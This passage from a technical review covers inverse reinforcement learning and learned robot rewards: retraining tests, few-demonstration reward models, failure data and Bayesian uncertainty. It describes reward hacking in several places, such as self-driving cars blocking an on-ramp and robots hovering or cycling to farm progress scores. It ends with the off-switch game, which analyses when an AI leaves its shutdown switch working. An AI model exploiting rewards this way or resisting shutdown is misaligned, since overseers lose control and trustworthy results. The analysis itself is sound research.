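| Method | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard IRL with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Standard IRL with past trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All changes except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

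Resets made the most difference, and with five learners, resets alone helped nearly as much as all the changes together. This supports the explanation that the classifier sees too few bad policies. A larger network didn't help, so the original network was probably large enough to represent the reward. Correlation is an imperfect measure because potential shaping can lower it without changing which policies are better, but the retrained policies also improved.

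Retraining on the IRL++ reward gave much better policies, but it was slow in the walker and ant tasks. A reward can have the right optimal policy and still give a beginner little guidance. Sapora and colleagues therefore added a learned shaping term, which changes the timing of the reward without changing the best policy. They found it by an evolutionary search:

1. Make 64 random variations of the current shaping term.
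2. Train a new policy on the learned reward plus each variation, and record its score throughout training.
3. Move the shaping term towards the variations with the largest total score, so that fast learning counts as well as the final result.
4. Repeat for 300 generations.

The full method, EvIL, matched or exceeded the expert on the hopper and humanoid. On the ant, it scored thousands of points higher than standard IRL. When the expert's value estimates were used as the shaping term instead, learning slowed in three of the four tasks. Sapora and colleagues suspect that those estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, whereas a new policy needs guidance in other states.

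They then tested transfer in two ways. In one test, the environment replaced 5% of the robot's actions with random ones. In the other, they randomly changed the lengths of the robot's limbs and the range of its joints, and averaged the results over ten variants of each robot. EvIL did best in both, followed by IRL++ and then behavioural cloning, which got notably worse when the body changed. With the random actions, the shaping term improved final performance as well as training speed. In theory the term can't change which policy is best, so training without it must have stopped short of the optimum. Some retraining failures therefore happen because training doesn't fully optimise the reward, rather than because the reward ranks the wrong policy highest.

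The search takes 64 × 300 = 19,200 training runs, although each covers only part of a full run. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that in the real world it would probably use more resources than it saved, so the method needs a reasonably accurate simulator.

### Better training, worse reward

McKinney and colleagues found similar failures in rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectory segments. These were not IRL rewards, and a computer generated the preferences from the true reward. But like adversarial IRL, the procedure trains a policy alongside the reward, and that policy supplies the segments to compare.

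On the half-cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long they trained this first policy, up to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training made the first policy better but the new policies worse, so choosing the training length by the first policy's performance would have given the worst reward for retraining.

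McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of data is the cause. A well-trained first policy produces mostly good segments, so the comparisons contain little information about bad behaviour or how to progress from bad to good. With 1 million steps, the segments were spread much more evenly. Expert demonstrations and the datasets of successful attempts used to train some robot reward models are at least as one-sided as the well-trained policy's segments.

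The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where training beyond about 400,000 steps increased the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, but the new policies performed no worse.

A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, separated by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward function rewarded staying in one of them, the "inside" room. The first policy learned to stay there, so the comparisons provided little information about the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave very high rewards to squares in it. Some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly instead of training them, so the poor results came from the learned reward.

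Averaging five reward networks solved the problem. Every new policy then did at least as well as the first policy trained alongside the same reward. The first policies hardly changed, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

In the cup example, if five networks make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 options is overrated by about 0.7 instead of 1.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is overrated by about 1.25. If all five networks make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Networks with different random starting weights tend to predict different rewards for an empty room, but they may well all rely on the same false feature, such as the spoon's signed distance from the mouth in the feeding task of Tien and colleagues. An ensemble therefore helps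 more when data is missing than when it is misleading.

### Later retests

Some tests that retrain a policy on a learned reward have had good results. *f-IRL* (2020) reported that new policies came close to the expert when trained on rewards from its own method or from maximum entropy IRL, so the failures are not common to all of IRL. McKinney and colleagues later called for more papers to test rewards by retraining.

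*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a policy against a changing reward. Its method, LFIRL, first fits a model of the expert's actions and uses it to estimate how small changes to an action affect its value. This leaves an unknown constant in each state, which is the potential-shaping ambiguity again. LFIRL resolves this ambiguity by favoring small rewards and setting the value of finished episodes to zero, and then calculates the reward from the values.

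New policies trained on the LFIRL reward did best or nearly best in most of the maze and kitchen tasks. Across six tasks, the rank correlation between the LFIRL reward and the true reward averaged 0.85, compared with 0.54–0.76 for eight other methods. Performance fell when the method had only half or a quarter of the demonstrations. The new policies ran in the original environments, so the results don't show whether the reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

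Retraining is easier when the new policy starts close to the expert. In a language-model experiment in *IR³* (2026), a policy trained on the recovered reward scored 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 4.55 for the expert and 2.15 for the baseline model. By the paper's measure, the baseline's outputs were already statistically close to the expert's. A robot policy that starts with random movements is much further from the expert.

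Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect data from policies trained on the reward they are correcting. They start from a flawed hand-written reward, so this is not IRL either. In their traffic task, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can join the motorway and slow it down. The method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for steps that were rated too highly. It then repeats the process with the corrected reward, adding any new loopholes the policy finds to the training data.

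New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds were near-optimal in the traffic task, a pandemic-policy task and an insulin-dosing task with a simulated diabetic patient. Training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the first two, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is practical, but a reward that is reliable only for a fixed amount of training is hard to reuse with a different robot or a stronger algorithm.

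### Retraining in a new environment

Coverage is harder when the environment changes, because even a perfect policy then has to visit different states. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from one expert can transfer to local changes in the dynamics. Its guarantee for any dynamics requires at least two experts whose environments differ enough.

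In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps in coverage with demonstrations of other tasks. They pool data from agents that have different rewards but share an environment, and assume that all the rewards are combinations of a few common components. The demonstrations of one task can then miss some states, as long as demonstrations of other tasks visit them. In their experiments, the method recovered rewards even in states that a task's own demonstrations never reached, and new policies had lower regret in changed environments than policies from competing methods. The method needs many demonstrated tasks in the same environment, and it can't recover a preference that the shared components leave out.

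## Learning robot rewards from few demonstrations

Unlike a simulated expert, a person with a real robot cannot supply as many demonstrations as an experiment needs. The most useful data for learning a particular robot's reward are in-domain, meaning they come from the same robot, task and surroundings where the robot will use the reward. There are often only a few dozen such demonstrations per task, and hardly any show a failure.

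### Why in-domain data are scarce

Every demonstration takes both a person's and a robot's time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. Kinesthetic teaching is especially slow. As Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) describe in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, an operator pushes the arm through the whole motion, returns the objects to exactly where they started, and then has the robot replay the motion on camera.

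Extra computing power doesn't remove this bottleneck. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compare robots with language models, which can run in as many parallel copies as computing power allows and produce text that people can judge directly. A robot policy produces actions, and running them on a robot is still the only universally good way to find out what they lead to.

Sharing data between laboratories helps less than the number of demonstrations suggests. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection, contains about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, but many of its component datasets repeat one task in one scene. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore used at most 1,200 recordings from each dataset. Arms, grippers, cameras and objects also differ between laboratories, so the whole collection may contain nothing that resembles a particular kitchen.

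Small datasets tend to miss rare situations. Suppose a laptop is in the cup's path in 2% of runs. The probability that 50 independent demonstrations include no such run is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With five demonstrations the probability is about 90%, and getting it below 5% takes 149 demonstrations. If there are 20 different situations this rare, 50 demonstrations will miss about seven of them on average. If one operator records all the demonstrations in an afternoon, with the same cup and lighting, they are not independent, so the real coverage is probably worse.

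### How fast the error falls

Sample-complexity bounds give the number of demonstrations a learner needs for a given accuracy. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a rate of 1/n for a form of maximum causal entropy IRL, so the same reduction takes only ten times as many.

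The paper measures the error by the KL divergence between the expert's whole trajectories and those of the learned policy. If actions have certain outcomes and the expert fits the model exactly, the average error approaches

d / (2n)

as n grows, where d is the number of reward features. With 15 features and 50 demonstrations, this gives 0.15. With five demonstrations it gives 1.5, although the formula is unreliable for so few. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error in the feature weights, which shows that no algorithm can improve on the 1/n rate in this setting.

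The result relies on several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features. A neural network that learns its own features from camera images doesn't qualify.
- The learner can work out the best policy for any candidate reward, so it needs access to the environment or an accurate model of it.
- Every change to the feature weights would change the expert's behaviour.
- There are enough demonstrations for the fast rate to apply. The number is larger when some weights have little effect on behaviour.

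The expert doesn't have to fit the model, but if none of the rewards the model allows explains the expert's behaviour, more demonstrations don't remove the resulting error. Behavioural cloning can also reach the 1/n rate when a simple policy fits the expert, so inverse reinforcement learning has a statistical advantage only when the reward is simpler than the policy.

For a robot that has to work in new conditions, a bigger concern is that the bound weights errors by their effect on the expert's behaviour. If the penalty for passing over a laptop matters in 2% of runs, only one demonstration in 50 provides information about it. Estimating this penalty as precisely as one that matters in every run therefore takes about 50 times as many demonstrations. An error in it barely affects the bound, but it matters much more if the robot moves to an office with a laptop on every desk.

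### The missing failures

The second gap is the lack of failures, and more expert demonstrations would not fill it. Tian and colleagues explain that most robot datasets are made for imitation learning, so their creators deliberately filter out failures. Collecting failures on purpose is slow and can be dangerous.

But a robot that is still learning mostly fails. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, described below, the robot succeeded in 5% of attempts at one task and 10% at another before reinforcement learning. So the learned reward first has to guide the robot through situations missing from the demonstrations. For example, a set of perfect deliveries doesn't establish that a cup on the floor should get a lower reward than a cup in the gripper.

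Even a fairly accurate reward can mislead a robot that rarely succeeds. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to detect success in a simulated pick-and-place task. It recognised every real success, but it also reported success in 26% of clips that ended too early. Suppose it makes the same mistake at the same rate on failed attempts, and the robot succeeds 5% of the time. In 100 attempts, the robot gets about 5 rewards for successes and 25 for failures, so five in six rewards reinforce failed attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a policy on rewards of this kind in a simulated assembly task. Its predicted reward rose during training, but it never completed the task.

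### Scoring progress instead of inferring preferences

Most recent robot reward models estimate from a video and an instruction how far a task has progressed or whether it has succeeded. They don't infer which preferences would explain the demonstrator's choices, so detectors like this one are not products of IRL.

ReWiND, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested, shows the difference. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, training pushes the score rₜ towards t/T. For an artificially altered video, it pushes the score rₜ⁻ towards zero:

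loss = Σₜ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²]

This requires no behavioural model, transition function or discount factor, so a wrong value of β or an overlooked slip of the gripper cannot distort the score. But it assumes that every moment of a demonstration brings the robot closer to success. If the operator stops to think for two seconds in a ten-second demonstration, the target rises by 0.2 while nothing happens. If the operator takes a detour round the laptop, the target rises as steadily as on a direct path. An IRL method with a suitable feature could infer from the detour that the operator wants to protect the laptop, but these targets contain no such information.

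Progress scores can also be risky to use as rewards. If a robot receives its progress score as a reward at every step, holding the cup just above the table at a score of 0.9 earns 90 over 100 steps, but setting the cup down after 20 steps ends the episode with at most 20.

In other respects, progress scores have the same faults as rewards from IRL. Many different functions fit the same demonstrations, the model can rely on features that accompany success without causing it, and a new policy can exploit whatever the model scores too highly.

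Tian and colleagues compared ReWiND with two other models. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames of a video, while Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained to predict progress. Tian and colleagues used real robot attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies and score the results, and measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would match the evaluator half the time.

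The models' scores agreed with people's judgments on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. In a separate video, a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

Tian and colleagues argue that the lack of signals cameras miss, such as forces and sounds, doesn't explain the problem, because people can judge these attempts accurately without them. They also argue that although vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, those examples rarely show a robot or come with a human judgement of how bad the behaviour was.

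### Borrowing from other tasks and robots

An early response to scarce data was to learn a prior from other tasks. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kelvin Xu, Ratner and colleagues used demonstrations of related tasks to give IRL a starting point, so that it could learn a new reward from a few demonstrations. They tested the method on simulated navigation. Such a prior helps only if the new task resembles the old ones.

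Vision-language reward models apply the same idea on a much larger scale. Lee and colleagues built theirs, RoboReward, from general-purpose models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained these on about 45,000 pairs of a video and a score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Open X-Embodiment supplied mostly successes, so they made failures out of them in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as no success at all if the instruction is to clean the pot.
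- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the task remained unfinished.

Neither method can produce an example of a robot dropping the pepper. The only natural failures in the training data came from RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot.

The larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 0.67 points on a test set of 2,831 recordings with human-checked labels. This was the lowest error among 22 models, most of them general-purpose models from 2025. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. The RoboReward model's error reached 1.39 points on recordings of a two-armed robot, and GPT-5's was 0.28 on one laboratory's recordings and 1.37 on another's.

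Training the smaller model without the artificial failures raised its overall error from 0.85 to 1.45, but most of the test set contains artificial failures made in the same ways. On the RoboArena recordings, where the failures are real, training without the artificial ones barely changed the error (0.80 instead of 0.81). The experiment therefore doesn't show that artificial failures teach a model to recognise real ones.

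An experiment on a real robot is more informative. Lee and colleagues used a WidowX, a small arm with six joints, and a policy that already knew many tasks. They improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. RoboReward had no demonstrations of either task in these settings. These are the success rates over 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
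|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is an improvement without any in-domain data, but it is an easier test of the reward than retraining from scratch. The reinforcement learning method leaves the original policy frozen and only chooses the noise that the policy turns into actions. The robot stays close to behaviour it has already learned, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

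RoboReward did worse in Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments on four simulated Meta-World tasks. Policies trained on its scores almost never succeeded, while policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60–80% success.

Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, adapts a success detector to a task by rewriting the detector's instructions. People label the moment of success in 3–10 demonstrations, and the method cuts each demonstration into clips, one ending at each possible moment. A second model generates a new instruction from examples of the detector's mistakes, and the method keeps the instruction if it reduces the errors. The objective gives 100 times as much weight to the share of clips ending before success that the detector correctly rejects as to the share of successes it recognises.

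In the pick-and-place task, this reduced false reports of success from 26% to zero, but the detector then recognised only 69% of real successes. Both figures come from the clips used for tuning, which show unfinished successes rather than failures.

The method also worked on a Franka, a research arm with seven joints, which was given the task of putting a lid on a pot. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations and used 10 to tune the instruction. After about 100 practice attempts, the policy's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written test for success. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the tuned instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and stop working if the visual conditions change.

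### A reward program from five demonstrations

A model trained on images can mistake a familiar background for progress. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, avoid this by removing most of the image. Their method, FLORA, learns a short program from five demonstrations:

1. It locates the gripper, the object and the target in the video, and tracks points on each in three dimensions. Expressing their positions relative to the objects removes colour, texture and most of the effect of the camera angle.
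2. A language model divides the task into stages and labels each frame of the demonstrations.
3. The language model writes programs that calculate a progress score φ from the tracked points, and a numerical search tunes their thresholds and weights. A good program identifies the stages correctly, and its score rises steadily during the demonstrations. The method uses three demonstrations for tuning and keeps two to check the result.
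4. It combines the score with a success signal R, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise:

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

m is the highest milestone the robot has reached so far, and Ψ(m) is the total bonus for reaching it. The bonus preserves some credit for lifting the cup even if the robot drops it at the end. Without it, that robot would get nearly the same total reward as one that never touches the cup, because φ falls back to its starting value.

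Xu and colleagues tested the reward on a Franka arm. The policies also had demonstrations to learn from, 20 for the light bulb and 5 for each of the other tasks. The comparison model was a version of ReWiND trained on Open X-Embodiment and the task's demonstrations. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts:

| Task and training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
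| Opening a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a light bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Opening a box after a 10 × 10 cm shift, 30 minutes | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Opening a box with the camera turned by almost 45°, 30 minutes | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Opening a different box (two boxes), 30 minutes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 18 and 17 |

ReWiND caught up on the first two tasks after 40 minutes. In the last three rows, FLORA reused the reward from the original box unchanged, but each policy trained in the new conditions.

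The program mattered as much as the tracking. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points, the score followed progress through successful attempts slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97. But when the score was used to rank successful, partly successful and random attempts, its correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Testing a progress score only on successful attempts can therefore miss its worst errors.

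Five demonstrations were enough only if they were varied. In a simulated lever-pulling task, the ranking correlation at new positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of positions, but 0.17 when they covered an eighth of it. The method tolerated three noisy demonstrations out of five, but with five noisy ones the correlation fell to 0.13.

### Whether shaping eliminates reward hacking

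Xu and colleagues claim that their formula eliminates reward hacking by construction. Their proof is a version of the potential-shaping argument, so even a badly wrong φ does not change which policy is best under the success signal R.

The shaping doesn't correct errors in R, which came from a classifier in the Franka experiments. If the classifier mistakes a half-open box for an open one, half-opening the box is optimal with or without the shaping. The shaping also doesn't add a lasting penalty for spilling if R contains none. FLORA uses the demonstrations only to learn the part of the reward that doesn't affect which policy is best. The goal comes entirely from the success signal, so the method speeds up learning without inferring what the demonstrator wants.

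The proof also assumes that the task has no time limit. Suppose the episode stops after a fixed number of steps and the robot keeps its current progress score, φ. It can hover with the cup at φ = 0.9 or try to set it down, which succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise spills the cup and returns φ to zero. Success earns R = 1 and leaves φ at 1. Ignoring discounting and milestones, trying earns 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, while hovering earns 0.9. Under the success signal alone, trying earns 0.2 on average and hovering earns nothing. Setting φ to zero at the end of every episode removes the problem, and the theorem doesn't apply without this step.

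Finally, the shaping can still hinder learning. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, which lowers φ. In theory, the second attempt makes up for the loss, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the signal discourages this kind of recovery.

### Human video and predicted motion

People can film themselves doing a task without using a robot, so human video is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations. But a human hand has five fingers and can move in ways that a two-fingered gripper cannot, so a reward that depends on how the hand looks around a cup may not recognise a good robotic grasp. Many human videos also come from a camera worn by the person doing the task, whereas a robot often uses a fixed camera beside the table.

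In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a mixture of such videos and Open X-Embodiment demonstrations that included no failed attempts. Given the instruction and the last few frames, the model predicts how the scene would change over the next half-second of a successful attempt, rather than estimating progress. It then compares this prediction with what actually happened.

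An image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, so a change in the scene is an arrow from one list to the next. Let v be the predicted arrow, u the actual one, and m the length of the shorter arrow divided by the length of the longer one. The score is

r = m · cos(u, v) − 0.3 (1 − m)

where cos(u, v) is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The scores for some simple cases are:

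| Actual change compared with the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Same direction, same size | 1 |
| Same direction, half or twice the size | 0.35 |
| No change | −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, twice the size | −0.65 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 |

A robot that stops just above the table therefore loses reward, whereas a progress score might remain high.

Zhang and colleagues first tested Dream2Reward by training policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained with Dream2Reward reached almost full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. Among the 20% of saved microwave policies with the highest learned reward, those trained with Dream2Reward succeeded every time and those trained with Robo-Dopamine succeeded 0.5% of the time. This is good evidence that Dream2Reward is less prone to reward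 hacking than Robo-Dopamine, though only on two tasks.

However, the formula still allows reward hacking. Suppose the predicted change stays the same while the robot moves forwards at the expected speed for two half-second periods, then returns at twice that speed in one period. Its total reward is 1 + 1 − 0.65 = 1.35 and it ends where it started, so repeating the cycle could earn more than finishing the task. Potential shaping would cancel these rewards, but Dream2Reward's score is not a difference in potential. This behaviour did not appear in the experiments.

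On a real robot, Zhang and colleagues used four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate and inserting a package into a bag. For each task, they fine-tuned an existing policy on 50 human demonstrations and recorded 50 attempts by that policy. The reward models scored all 100 recordings, and the researchers used the scores to guide the policy's choice of actions:

| Reward model | Successes in 200 attempts |
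|---|---|
| None (behavioural cloning) | 34 (17%) |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 (22.5%) |
| Robometer | 56 (28%) |
| Dream2Reward | 69 (34.5%) |

Robometer is a general robot reward model trained on both successes and failures. Dream2Reward's lead over cloning is clear, but its lead over Robometer is only about 1.4 standard errors. The robot learned from a fixed set of recordings, so it had no chance to practise and discover flaws in the reward.

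Dream2Reward also separated successful from failed recordings well, scoring a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 95% of the time. However, human demonstrations made up 200 of the 234 successes, while all 166 failures came from the policy, so a score that only detected human control would have done well too. None of the experiments removed the human videos from the training data, so the videos' contribution is unknown.

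### Collecting failures on purpose

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues measured directly what failures add and which kinds are worth collecting. They compared four sources on a Franka arm:

| Source | How they produced each failure | Recordings per task in the robot experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator guided the arm through a mistake, then the robot replayed it | 5 |
| Policy attempts | An existing policy tried the task, and the researchers recorded what happened | 10 |
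| Human video | A person made the mistake by hand in the same scene | 10 |
| Simulation | A script altered a successful demonstration in a 3D copy of the scene | 10 |

People scored the first three kinds of recording, and the simulator scored the fourth. The researchers used each set to adapt Robometer. They then trained a policy on three tasks with each adapted version and tested the policy 20 times per task.

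The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Kinesthetic teaching did best, but its lead over the worst source was only about 1.6 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking of the sources. In a separate test with five recordings per task from each source, Robometer ranked attempts better after learning from human video than after learning from the robot policy's own attempts. Human video was therefore useful even though it showed a hand instead of a gripper, at least when both worked in the same scene.

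In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. Training with this score reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. The reward also included a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, but this correct success signal did not make up for the misleading progress score.

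Adding more failures did not always help. Training on ten policy attempts per task improved Robometer as much as five kinesthetic recordings did, but with 20 attempts it ranked attempts worse than before adaptation. Simulated failures also helped up to about ten per task but hurt at 25–30. Training also ran longer on the larger sets, so either the extra data or the extra training could be the cause.

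How a model receives the failures also matters. Tian and colleagues added failures from the same tasks to the text and images they gave GVL, without retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference, but videos improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. In the hardest tasks, pouring and using tools, agreement improved by about 10%, but only when the videos had a score for every moment. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues gave GVL videos with only one score each, GVL barely improved. They also used an older language model, so the detailed scores may not be the only reason for the difference.

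It is also hard to tell in advance whether a reward is good enough to train on. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained with that model. On the real robot, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 across 15 combinations of reward and task, and this could easily be due to chance. They could identify the broken cup-stacking reward by testing on recordings, but they could not reliably pick the best of the others.

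## Whether uncertainty about the reward protects against error

A robot that optimises a single learned reward ignores the chance that the reward is wrong. One proposed safeguard is to keep a probability distribution over rewards, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and to use the whole distribution when choosing actions. The robot can then avoid actions that some plausible rewards penalise heavily, ask for demonstrations where the rewards differ, and let people overrule it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends Bayesian IRL to larger problems, recommends using the distribution to train robust policies and to choose which data to collect next.

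### Bounding the loss from a few demonstrations

A distribution over rewards lets a robot estimate how badly its policy might do, even though it doesn't know the true reward. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for this, and Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes it in detail. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features:

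1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior. The absolute values of each reward's weights sum to 1, because otherwise rescaling a reward could make the loss any size.
2. For each sampled reward, calculate how far the robot's policy falls short of the best possible policy.
3. Sort these losses and find the value that 95% of them do not exceed. In finance, this is called the value at risk.
4. Move slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, this means taking roughly the 961st loss instead of the 950th.

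Brown tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain, and compared it with an older bound by Syed and Schapire, which relies on estimating the expert's feature totals:

| Demonstrations | Bayesian bound on the loss | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |

No policy could lose more than 10 on these grids, so the older bound was useless at all three sizes. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. The Bayesian bound was at least as high as the true loss about 98% of the time.

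*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses the bound to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. It measures the loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one. On a 5 × 5 grid, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. On a set of similar grids, older bounds would require at least 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 50%, and at least 1.6 million for a loss below 10%.

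In a study with 11 people, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid task and 25% of those in a driving task. Two simpler stopping rules needed demonstrations in 45–69% of the states. Participants did not rate the resulting policies significantly higher, but the robot had learned them from fewer demonstrations.

The Bayesian bound is so much smaller because it assumes much more. It is calculated from the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the underlying model of the demonstrator's behaviour. When Brown's simulated demonstrator had a 20% chance of acting randomly at each step, the bounds were accurate for an assumed β between 1 and 10. At β = 50, the learner treated random actions as deliberate, and the bound was often lower than the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that false declarations of sufficiency stayed below 5% until about 20% of demonstrations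 were suboptimal. Their method also assumes that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features.

### Confidence in a false hypothesis

Suppose a person picks route A over route B 70% of the time, and the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses. One reward makes A better by 2.2, which at β = 1 predicts that the person will pick A 90% of the time. The other makes B better by 0.4, which predicts 40%. Both are false. After 200 typical observations, with 140 choices of A and 60 of B, the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis are

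(0.9/0.4)¹⁴⁰ × (0.1/0.6)⁶⁰ ≈ 400 to 1

The 90% hypothesis is only slightly less wrong than the 40% hypothesis, with a KL divergence from the truth of 0.154 compared with 0.184. But the difference of 0.03 adds up with every observation, and after 1,000 typical choices the odds favor the 90% hypothesis by more than ten trillion to 1.

With limited data, the learner can assign just as high a probability to the worse hypothesis. If the person chose A 133 times instead of 140, about one standard deviation fewer, the odds that B is better would be about 200,000 to 1. The robot would then take route B, and Brown's method would put the 95% bound on its loss at zero. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the true loss is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

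The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the theorems showing that, under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The posterior's width is also unreliable, because a 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing even that hypothesis.

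One fix Jewson describes is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, so that each observation counts for less. At w = 0.1, the 400 to 1 odds fall to less than 2 to 1. But after 2,000 typical choices they return to 400 to 1, so a fixed w only delays the false confidence.

*Posterior contraction under misspecification and heteroscedasticity in non-linear inverse problems* (2026) gives conditions under which Bayesian inference about some physical systems converges on the truth even when the model is wrong. The proof uses stability estimates, which roughly mean that similar predictions must come from similar parameters. IRL generally lacks this stability because, as Skalse and Abate proved, very different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour.

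### Why an uncertain machine might accept correction

Some researchers hope that uncertainty will also make machines accept correction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a human and a robot as players in a game with a shared reward. Only the human knows the reward's parameters, and the robot starts with a prior over them. Both can earn more reward if the robot learns the parameters, so the human has a reason to teach them.

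Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this idea to shutdown. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Let U be the action's utility to the human, with shutdown worth 0. The argument has five premises:

1. The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility.
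2. The robot is unsure of U and gives some probability to both positive and negative values.
3. The human knows whether U is positive, and allows the action only if it isn't negative.
4. The robot knows that the human decides this way.
5. Waiting has no cost, and the human's decision is the only way to learn more about U.

The expected value of waiting is then E[max(U, 0)], which is more than the E[U] from acting at once or the 0 from shutting down. The robot leaves its off switch working because the human will use it only when shutting down is better than acting.

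*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that may book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, since there is a 60% chance of approval and an approved booking is worth 30 on average.

The incentive weakens if the human's answer may be wrong. The last column below assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions:

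| Possible values of the booking | Book at once | Ask first, answers always right | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

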